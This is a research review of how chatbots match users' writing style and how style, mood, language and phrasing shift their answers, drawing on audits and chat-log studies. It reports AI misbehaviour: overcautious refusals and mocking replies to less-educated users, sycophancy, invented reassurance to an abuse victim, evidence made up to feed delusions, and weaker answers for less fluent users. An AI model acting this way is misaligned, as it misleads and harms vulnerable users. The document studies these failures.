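*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) treats moral reframing as one form of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. For instance, a charity recruiting volunteers might stress networking to people who want contacts and the benefits to society to people with altruistic aims. The meta-analysis combined 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Matched messages did better than comparison messages by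 an average of r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22) on outcomes that included attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

A correlation of .20 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read a matched message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who read a comparison message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching had no effect. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that other kinds of message matching, such as fitting a message to people's age or their beliefs about a risk, usually average less than r = .10, which corresponds to about 56% or lower.

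The effects varied widely between experiments. They were larger when researchers matched a message to the situation than when they matched it to a lasting difference between people, and larger when researchers created the motive than when they measured an existing one. An assistant that guesses a user's values from a passing remark is matching to a lasting difference and an existing motive, the two conditions with smaller effects.

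The average may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which matching failed. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues included sensitivity analyses and funnel plots, which can show whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. These checks can suggest that studies are missing, but they can't recover their results. It is therefore safer to treat r = .20 as a generous estimate than as a central one.

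Another problem is that many experiments compared a matched message with a mismatched one, so a difference between them could mean that the match attracted people, the mismatch put them off, or both. Suppose average agreement on a 100-point scale is 50 after a neutral message, 52 after a matched one and 44 after a mismatched one. An experimenter who compared only the last two would report an 8-point advantage for matching, although only 2 of those points came from the match.

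Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tried to separate the two effects named in their title, *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* In their first experiment, 689 American adults rated their reasons for volunteering, such as helping their careers or acting on their values, and then read one of seven messages about a volunteer organization. Messages did substantially worse when they conflicted with a reader's motives, especially motives the reader held strongly.

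The preregistered second experiment applied the same idea to politics. Its 1,101 participants were split about equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Appealing to the other side's values, such as conservative values for liberal readers, did more harm than appealing to readers' own side's values did good. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues conclude that a neutral message may sometimes be the best choice, and it also takes less work to write.

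In the vaccine example, the plain reply doesn't clash with the parent's wish to keep things natural, so the reply about building the body's own defences might persuade her only slightly more, with an effect smaller than r = .20. A reply that scoffed at "natural" parenting could weaken the case for vaccination much more than the framed reply strengthens it.

### Does a matched style persuade?

In communication between people, the evidence for matched framing is much stronger than the evidence for matched style. Hundreds of experiments have measured the effect of matched framing on attitudes and behaviour. The average effect, even if it is inflated, is large enough to matter to anyone who writes to millions of people. Matched framing also gives people different reasons, so a person who responds to it may be using good judgement.

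Copying a person's words has sometimes earned the copier a larger tip or a better deal, but several of the experiments were small, and preregistered tests have found no reliable effect on liking or cooperation. The best evidence that a matched manner persuades comes from a virtual character's head movements, which are very different from wording. The figure of r = .20 is not evidence about style either. Both literatures use the word "matching", but the messages behind that figure appealed to people's motives and did not have to sound like them. This research therefore doesn't justify the general claim that style-matched messages persuade more.

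A small effect of style on belief could still exist. None of the experiments on copied wording varied only the style of an argument and measured what readers believed afterward. If style works only by making people like the speaker a little more, detecting its effect on belief could take thousands of people per group, as calculated earlier. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group on average.

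## How far deployed chatbots match their users

If chatbots match their users much more closely than people match each other, even a weak effect of style on belief could add up. Most researchers who have looked for this in records of real conversations conclude that chatbots adjust to users more than users adjust to chatbots, although the two still write quite differently. These records don't include what the users believed before and after, so researchers can use them to measure matching but not to tell whether it steers users' beliefs.

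### Who adapts to whom

An LSM score can't show which party adjusted. For *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Terra Blevins therefore used a directional measure that Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee introduced in 2011, which gives the user and the chatbot separate scores. For a feature such as negation, the chatbot's score is:

coordination = P(reply has the feature | user's message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

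Suppose a chatbot answers 200 messages (the numbers here are invented). Fifty of the messages contain a negation, and so do 40 of the replies to those 50 (80%). Across all 200 replies, 120 contain a negation (60%). The chatbot's score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. If it used negations equally often whatever the user wrote, it would score zero, and a negative score would mean divergence. Swapping the roles gives the user's score.

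Scores for very common words are always small. If 95% of a chatbot's replies contain a preposition, its preposition score can't exceed 0.05, however closely it follows the user. Long replies contain nearly every common type of word, so a wordy chatbot can't score high on most function words.

Blevins applied the measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. For comparison, Blevins scored two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats.

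| Who is adapting (English) | Function words | Common nouns | Negations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT to its users | .068 | .442 | .213 |
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 | .081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 | −.005 |
| People in support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 | .011 to .012 |

ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as much as they matched its own, and their nouns about three times as much. It also matched users more than they matched it in the other seven languages, by at least 95% on function words and at least 214% on nouns. Users matched ChatGPT about as much as people matched each other.

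The noun scores probably overstate how much ChatGPT copied anyone's style. The English nouns Blevins counted include "code", "story" and "customer", and a reply to someone who wants help with a story will almost certainly contain "story". Blevins tried to limit this by picking nouns that have synonyms, but noun choice still depends a lot on the topic. The high negation score may have a similar explanation. It is hard to answer "why won't my printer work?" in several paragraphs without writing "not", whereas a person in a support chat can type "try restarting it". Many replies also contain no negation at all, so this score has more room to rise than the one for prepositions.

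Pickering and Garrod conjectured that people who adopt someone's loaded words may drift toward that person's views. Blevins's results suggest that users pick up ChatGPT's nouns only about as readily as they would another person's. But most of the nouns counted, such as "file" and "process", imply no judgement, so the results don't show whether users adopt loaded terms like "toxin load" or "a gentler schedule".

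All of these transcripts come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The comparisons with conversations between people cover only English.

### Following a user without sounding like one

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, also used WildChat but reached the apparently opposite conclusion that chatbots match their users' style rather poorly. Across about 29,000 English conversations, LSM averaged roughly .68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The makers of the word-counting software they used say that most conversations score between .83 and .94. In a second collection, which covers 25 chatbots, the averages ranged from .63 to .72.

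Both results can be right, because a chatbot can adjust to a user's style and still be far from it. Suppose personal pronouns make up 8% of one user's words and 16% of another's, and a chatbot uses 4% with the first user and 8% with the second. It has doubled its pronoun use for the user who uses more of them. Yet its LSM score for pronouns is .67 with both users (1 − 4/12 and 1 − 8/24), which is about the WildChat average, because LSM measures the remaining gap and doesn't capture the adjustment. LSM also gives rarer words a lower score for the same percentage-point gap, which helps explain why negation has the highest function-word score in Blevins's English results but usually the lowest in Durandard and colleagues'.

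The comparison with people is also a bit unfair to the chatbots, because WildChat users often want code or essays, and a person who writes an essay on request wouldn't sound much like the person who asked for it.

Still, chatbots seem to have house styles. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models' writing across several registers and found that models tended to write more like others in their own family than like models from other families. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference paper from August 2026, examined 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong and found that about 77% converged in meaning, while about 57% diverged in linguistic style. Where accommodation occurred, the AI did more of it than the user.

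### Does matching build up?

For the most part, chatbots don't seem to match their users more with every exchange. If they did, long conversations would deserve special concern. Blevins tested 32 trends, covering users and ChatGPT, function words and nouns, and the different languages. Ten were statistically significant, in both directions. Durandard and colleagues found that LSM fell slightly after the first exchange and then stayed level.

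In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. They measured how similar each message's function words were to those in the message before it, then subtracted the message's similarity to a random message from someone else's conversation. A positive difference means that the message's function words are closer to the conversation partner's than to a stranger's.

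GPT-4o's gap was .171 in its first reply. Over the next ten replies it averaged .068 and showed no trend, so the model did most of its adapting right away. Users had a smaller average gap, .037, but it grew by about .004 per turn. The growth came entirely from first-person singular pronouns (such as "I") and second-person pronouns (such as "you"). Chen and colleagues suggest that users may be changing how they present themselves.

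The rise in similarity is small, though it would matter if it held up. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations. People also say "I" less as phone calls between strangers go on, so some of the change may just be users settling into the conversation. The rise appeared only in a mixed group of conversations that included role-play, brainstorming and casual chat, and not in conversations about coding. Only 22 of the 1,319 conversations were requests for advice, where steering would matter most, and that is too few to draw conclusions from.

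Blevins measured something different from what Chen and colleagues measured, so their apparent disagreement about whether users converge over time may not be real. Blevins measured how strongly each message responded to the one before it, and notes that a user who responded equally strongly every time would have a flat score but could still write more and more like the chatbot as the small adjustments accumulated. Blevins adds that the pronoun result might be specific to the conversations that Chen and colleagues chose.

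Topic also makes the static gap reported by Chen and colleagues harder to interpret, because they drew their random comparison messages from conversations on any subject. Technical questions and answers both use articles and prepositions differently from small talk, so a user and a chatbot can look well matched just because they are discussing the same kind of thing. The users' gap was much larger in coding conversations (.055) than in the mixed group (.018).

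Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, analysed conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They report that 58 of 98 word categories converged as conversations went on, while 40 diverged. This split is weak evidence of growing similarity, because they counted a category as converging if its similarity rose faster than the average for all categories. Some categories will always beat that average, even if similarity is falling overall. Their test of direction is more useful. In a shorter report on the same data, *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, they found that users' earlier wording predicted the chatbot's later wording more often than the reverse.

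GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even Chen and colleagues' figures describe an old product. A chatbot released in 2026 may not have the same scores. Whether newer chatbots match their users more or less depends on what causes the matching.

### Where the matching comes from

In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth suggest that the matching comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Most documents keep to one style, often because they have one author, so a model predicts better if it continues a text in the same style, whether casual or formal. It would continue a conversation in the same way, matching the style the user has already set.

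The same tendency can carry over more than tone. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". The words are associated, but liking yellow doesn't make that job likely.

Blevins and colleagues tested sixteen openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model the first five turns of a dialogue between two people, taken from everyday conversations, film scripts or radio interviews, and had it write the next turn for one of the speakers. They compared each reply with the person's original one and with a random line from another dialogue. The models scored higher than the random lines on average function-word similarity in 44 of 48 tests. In 79% of tests, they also reused significantly more of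 the previous speaker's words than the original human reply did.

Some of this apparent matching comes from how it is scored. Only 27% of the human lines in one collection contained a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", so a model that rarely used quantifiers would match most lines without adapting to them. The directional measure avoids this problem because it subtracts how often the model uses such words anyway.

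Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to act as assistants, generally matched less than the purely pretrained versions. The exception was proper names, which the tuned models repeated more often than people did. Tuning seems to give a model its own style, which fits the evidence of house styles. However, Chen and colleagues link the mirroring of users' style to a common kind of later training, in which people rate a model's replies and developers train it to produce the kind raters prefer. This training might be expected to increase matching, since raters may well prefer replies that sound like them.

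Ratings are a better explanation for agreement. Augustin and colleagues describe the hypothesis that developers unintentionally made models sycophantic by training them on what people liked. If an assistant gets its user's phrasing mostly from pretraining and its flattery mostly from ratings, developers could reduce the flattery without making the assistant sound less like its user.

Memory and personality settings can also increase matching. A user's saved instruction to be casual, or notes the product stores on how the user likes to talk, can shape the first reply of a new conversation. Chen and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for GPT-4o's large initial gap, since their data doesn't include users' settings. An outside researcher who sees only the conversation may mistake a saved preference for spontaneous matching.

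Developers can also increase matching deliberately. Durandard and colleagues tried three ways with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, whose average LSM across 300 prompts was .644. Telling the model to be empathetic and focused on others raised the score to .667, and explaining the LSM formula to it raised the score to .672. The most effective method raised the score to .711 by making words from underused categories more likely, and words from overused ones less likely, as the model wrote. They regard closer matching as mostly desirable, but warn that it could help manipulative persuasion and want companies to tell users when a model is adapting to them.

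### Users who train their assistant's voice

Average scores show little about how users experience matching. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks and gave interviews, and 22 of them shared a total of 75 chat transcripts.

In ten participants' transcripts, the assistant adopted words, names or a conversational style that the person liked. It called one "mate", another "brother" and another "star". When a participant opened a message with a thank-you and a "lol" in brackets, the reply began with "LOL", also in brackets. But the assistants' messages averaged 266 words and the participants' 38, so an assistant could copy a user's slang while still writing seven times as much.

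Users caused some of the matching themselves. They told their assistants to write less or to be more conversational, and some asked them to remember the change. Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the replies as part of how they came to trust them. One liked an assistant because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". This is customization in Giles and Gardikiotis's terms, and it seems more benign than adaptation the user doesn't know about. But users can choose how an assistant talks without checking what it tells them. Volpato and colleagues warn that customization may produce familiarity that feels like trust but isn't a good basis for it.

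Most participants said they judged the replies for themselves, and half worried about sycophancy. Informality didn't always work. One participant compared ChatGPT's attempts at it to "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang", which matches the theory's description of overaccommodation.

It is hard to attribute the participants' trust to the matched style, because the assistants did other things in the same chats that could explain it. They complimented or encouraged 16 participants and told 15 that their feelings were normal or understandable. When one participant feared that an abusive relative would track them down, the assistant falsely claimed that it had seen many people in that situation and that none of their abusers had found them. If that reply made the participant feel safer, the reason was probably the invented evidence rather than the style.

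The sample also favours satisfied users. Volpato and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every week, which excluded anyone who had quit because they found the style off-putting.

### Liv and the GPT-4o update

Two public episodes from 2025 often come up in discussions of chatbots that adapt too much, though neither was mainly about style. One involved Liv, an AI character that Meta ran on its social networks, whose profile presented it as a Black queer mother. In January 2025, the press reported that Liv had given different users different accounts of its family background.

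If Liv chose a background to suit each user, it changed the content of its answers to seem more like the person asking. A shared background gives people a reason to trust someone's account of their life, but Liv's background was fictional. A few published chats can't establish that Liv was adapting, because a language model that has to invent a childhood may invent a different one each time, even for the same person. Testing this would have required asking Liv the same question many times while changing only the cues about who was asking, but Meta soon took the character down.

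In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also said that memory could make the problem worse in some cases. This is fairly direct evidence that training on users' approval can change an assistant's stance. It doesn't show whether the updated model copied its users' wording more than before, or how many people changed their minds.

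### Chat logs from people with delusions

The most alarming cases involve people who developed or deepened false beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. Augustin and colleagues distinguish three chatbot behaviors in these conversations: linguistic alignment, or copying the form of the user's language; hyperpersonalized generation (their own term), or building new content from the user's ideas and history; and sycophancy. They propose that the three together can create an "amplification spiral". The behaviors correspond roughly to the lower, middle and top levels of the ladder used here.

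A case from press reports shows why it matters to distinguish matching a user's style from confirming their beliefs. A man who regarded Google's Gemini chatbot as his romantic partner, Xia, wrote in a panic that he couldn't reach her. Gemini usually wrote long replies, but this time it used short, plain sentences: "You have reached me. I am right here." The brevity matched his message and may well have made the reply more soothing. But the reply also confirmed that Xia existed, which a long, formal reply could have done too. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. It agreed that the receipt needed analysis and reportedly found references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. ChatGPT went well beyond copying his style by making up new evidence for his suspicions.

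*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. The chatbots often rephrased and extended what a user had written, telling users that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. Conversations tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest.

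Logs like these are useful because they record what the chatbot wrote, so nobody has to rely on a distressed person's memory. They can show whether an idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. They also show that a chatbot can keep validating a delusion for a very long time.

These cases are much weaker evidence about causes. A person whose delusion is growing may write more, and more insistently, which would keep the conversation going whatever the chatbot replied. Researchers also hear about people who came to harm but not about equally heavy users who didn't, so they can't tell how unusual these conversations were. Augustin and colleagues describe a patient who went back to a chatbot and became psychotic again, but who had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. They conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

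OpenAI reported that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if there are 800 million users. Many of them might have had those symptoms without using ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues describe a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

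The case for style as a cause is even weaker, because chatbots in these conversations usually agree with users while matching their wording. Separating the two effects would require replies that match the user's language but dispute the belief, and replies that endorse the belief in a different style. Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may be the most consequential of their three mechanisms, and they note that nobody has studied whether closer linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely.

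## When a user's way of writing changes the content of the answer

Researchers can use an audit to test whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's writing style. They put the same question to a model many times, change only how the user writes or who the user seems to be, and compare the claims in the replies. Chat logs can't provide this comparison because they hold only one version of each question. But because no real user reads the replies in an audit, it can't show whether anyone believes them.

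For a yes-or-no question, the comparison is a subtraction:

effect of style = P(yes | style A) − P(yes | style B)

Suppose a parent asks a model whether her baby can safely have all the shots on schedule, and it answers yes in 95 of 100 replies when she writes formally but in only 80 of 100 when she types the same question in hurried lower case. The effect is 15 percentage points. Nothing about the baby has changed, so the difference in register has changed the model's stance. Auditors run each version repeatedly because models choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can disagree.

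The subtraction isolates style only if the two versions differ in nothing else, which is hard to arrange.

### Facts that vary with the person asking

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took their examples of users' writing styles from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots. PRISM also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before each of about 530 test questions, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. They tested two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), and designed the questions so that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking.

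| Field | Example | Some average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Should I see a doctor about a two-day headache? | Both models advised older users to seek care less often, and most non-White groups more often than White users |
| Legal information | Can my employer legally fire me for taking medical leave? | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more answers in their favour than men |
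| Government benefits | Am I eligible for this veterans' benefit? | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they qualified |
| Politically charged facts | Do assault-weapon bans reduce mass shootings? | Answers leaned more conservative for older users, and more liberal for women and Hispanic users |
| Salary | What starting salary should I ask for? | Both models suggested less to non-White users than to White users |

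Kearney and colleagues called a model sensitive to a group on a question if its answers to that group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as men or White users. In some fields, the models were sensitive to some groups on more than half the questions. Llama 3's medical answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half.

These percentages show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. Each question was tested with thousands of different preceding conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The largest average salary gap was a little over $400. No single user would notice shifts this small, though they could add up across millions of people.

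The choice of questions probably made the percentages higher too. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues picked the versions of each question that the model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change. They also limited the models to one word or one number. A chatbot that could explain its answer might have given everyone with a headache the same advice about when to worry.

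A more basic problem is that the earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style. PRISM's organizers had asked some participants to discuss their values or something controversial. If older participants voiced more conservative opinions, a model that then leaned conservative may have been responding to those opinions rather than to their writing style. Some participants may also have stated their age. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation but acknowledge that they did not separate these cues. Each conversation also included another chatbot's replies, which may already have adapted to the person.

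Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the ethnicity results provide little evidence about African American English. Kearney and colleagues summarize earlier audits of that dialect, which had mixed results. In one, models gave harsher sentences to defendants whose tweets were in African American English, while another found no significant difference in the cities and universities that models recommended.

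Kearney and colleagues show that an unrelated conversation can change a model's answer to a factual question. The user's writing style, the "way you talk" in their title, is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, an auditor would have to rewrite the same conversation in several styles.

### Less fluent and less educated users

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying quality, graded from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these translations, each as a single request, to 34 open models. The models copied poor organization and limited vocabulary in their replies, but not misspellings or grammatical mistakes.

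Users who wrote better English also received better answers. Each extra point on a measure of fluency was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's overall quality, on a five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. If the trend is linear, a user with the lowest score on the fluency measure with the largest gain would lose about as much quality as they would by switching to a model a hundredth of the size.

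Style doesn't account for all of that. The content grade covers how well a request develops its ideas, and a person would also write a worse reply to an undeveloped request. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests matched for meaning, better spelling and vocabulary still helped, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. Another model rated the quality of the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (.55).

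An older audit, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question instead of using the user's own writing. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered less accurately when the biography described a non-native speaker or someone with little education. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described someone who was both, compared with under 4% without a biography.

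Some of Claude's replies were extreme cases of overaccommodation. Of the refusals to less educated users that Poole-Dayan and colleagues read, about 44% were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English ("I tink da monkey gonna learn"). These models are long out of date, and some of the biographies were caricatures. But the replies show a risk in guessing a user's background from their writing, since a wrong or crude guess could affect a reply's tone and accuracy.

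### The language of the question

The language a user writes in can change the position a model takes, even though replying in that language is the most obvious form of accommodation and few people would object to it. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told three older models that a friend held each opinion and asked for the model's own stance.

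| Share of opinions the model agreed with | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that training data reflects different cultural norms in different languages, and that measures against sycophancy work best in English. Culture can't easily explain why Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. The figures show that a bilingual person could get a different stance by switching languages, but not that the models were pandering, because the opinions belonged to a friend and a model might simply have agreed with what the friend thought.

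The quality of answers also varies with language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared answers to 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business. Every model tested did best in English and gave worse answers in at least one other language.

### Asking, hinting and insisting

Changing a single word can also change an answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, and told them to reply only yes or no. Parikh tested both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one over the other would cancel out.

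| How the user asks | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% yes | 41% yes | 68% yes |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with the hesitant user than with the one seeking confirmation. Part of the gap may come from a difference in meaning, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could be asking whether Luna *might* be better, and a model can say yes to that about either name. The third wording is less open to this reading, and the gap was smaller but still about 21 points.

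Newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones did, at least with the first wording. When users instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less than usual after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on it". Both phrasings make the user's preference clear, so the newer models seem to be reacting to the form of the question, which makes their resistance to "right?" weaker evidence of progress against sycophancy. Parikh can't tell whether they learned to distrust a phrase or are making some judgement that happens to correlate with it.

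The models also did not clearly do anything wrong, because someone who has settled on a name for their cat has given a decent reason to think it is the better name for them. This audit is therefore better evidence of how sensitive models are to wording than of how much harm that sensitivity does.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, seem to contradict Parikh, because their six models generally gave way more as the user sounded more certain. They used moral disputes, debate questions and comparisons of two answers, and added the user's view either for or against a given option. Their score was:

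S = log₁₀ [P(model picks A | user favours A) / P(model picks A | user opposes A)]

If a model picks A 80% of the time when the user favours it and 40% when the user opposes it, the ratio is 2, and S, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 0.30. When Llama 4 Scout compared answers, its S was 0.28 if the user phrased a tentative view as a command and 1.83 if the user sounded certain, so the ratio rose from about 2 to about 68.

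The two audits conflict less than they appear to. Parikh compared two tags, whereas the strongest effects in *SWAY* came from commands and plain statements. On the same task, Llama's score for statements that ended in a tag fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as the user sounded surer. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite an experiment in which models were more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion sways models, while a claim to expertise has little effect. So the parent may get a firmer answer by asking whether the schedule is too much than by saying she thinks it is.

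Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others. Bhalla and Gligorić brought the score close to zero for most models by making each one work out what it would have said if the user had suggested the opposite.

### Sad users and familiar users

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, studied whether models go easier on people who are upset. They gave seven models Reddit posts, first as an unnamed narrator's story to evaluate and then as a message from the user. They scored the position each reply took, ignoring its warmth and politeness. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone they had disliked in college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. One model called the narrator's conduct highly unethical. When the juror was a user who had been feeling sad, the same model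 said some satisfaction was understandable.

When narrators a model had judged to be in the wrong became the user, between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of them no longer received that verdict. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the first version asked for an evaluation, and a tactful person might also withhold a verdict nobody had asked for.

The results on mood are easier to interpret, since the user's post stayed the same and only the description of their feelings changed. Telling the model that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Since joy also had an effect, some of the softening may be a response to any personal detail rather than to vulnerability. On posts that stated an opinion, the model mostly evaded the question with sad or distressed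 users instead of agreeing with them. When GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion in its independent evaluation, distress made it 57.9 points more likely to take no position.

Telling a model who the user is can have a similar effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from particular fictional users, inviting the model to agree, and counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user before the message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

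A long earlier conversation with a different fictional person also slightly increased unjustified agreement, while a long conversation about maths and science reduced it. This matters for Kearney and colleagues' results because it suggests that personal conversation can change a later answer even when it contains no information about the person now asking.

### How a matched tone changes the claims

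Matching a user's tone can change what a reply claims, even if the reply doesn't openly agree with them. Certainty is the clearest case, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues list copying a user's certainty as a form of sycophancy. Suppose someone writes, "pretty sure this mole's nothing, had it for years". A reply in the same confident voice might be "Yeah, if you've had it for years it's nothing." A more careful reply would be that such moles are usually harmless. Dropping "usually" changes the claim as well as the tone. Conversely, a reply that matches a nervous user's tone could hedge a well-established fact with "might" and "perhaps".

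Matching a user's style can also remove caveats. When a user asks about a mole in a short, casual message, an equally short, casual reply may omit the advice to see a doctor if the mole changes shape or colour. A warm reply can likewise leave out criticism, as may have happened with the juror.

Repeating a user's loaded words can bring assumptions into the answer, as "toxin load" would in the vaccine example. A measure of shared vocabulary would count that repetition as successful matching. None of the audits described here counted how often models repeat such words, so this effect is plausible but untested.

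Training can create the link between tone and agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guideline for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model separately on guidelines for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when trained on guidelines that rewarded the opposite values. They had picked the 20 values because they expected this result. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

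The same researchers found less support for the idea that human ratings teach models to flatter. In three collections of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often in cases where agreement was justified. There is better evidence that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, as Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in a 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues.

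### When tone and facts come apart

Models can also change their tone a great deal without changing the facts. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave an unnamed model summaries of four statistical results. They asked for a neutral report, a strictly honest one, a brutally critical one, or one that searched hard for good news. Another model judged whether each report's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was slanted. The table leaves out the honest reports, which were mostly accurate and even in tone.

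| Wrong conclusion / slanted tone | Neutral request | Search for good news | Brutal criticism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Apparent effect with another explanation | 0% / 7% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, large study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| No clear effect, study too small to tell | 3% / 3% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

For the large study that found no effect, a request for good news slanted the tone of 90% of the reports but made none of their conclusions wrong. Reports got the facts wrong mainly when the study was too small to settle the matter, or when the user demanded criticism of a sound result. Balani and Panda emphasize the two worst combinations, but the 70% in the bottom row is also substantial. Not all the errors were flattering, since many reports on the small study claimed too confidently that there was no effect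 instead of claiming good news.

This is only indirect evidence about accommodation. The users gave explicit instructions, such as not to look for positive interpretations, so the model may have been following those rather than responding to their mood.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested situations like the parent's more directly by adding doubt to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the three small open models responded by presenting settled science as a debate. On climate change, Qwen2.5 softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral's answers barely changed. Llama 3.1 used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical.

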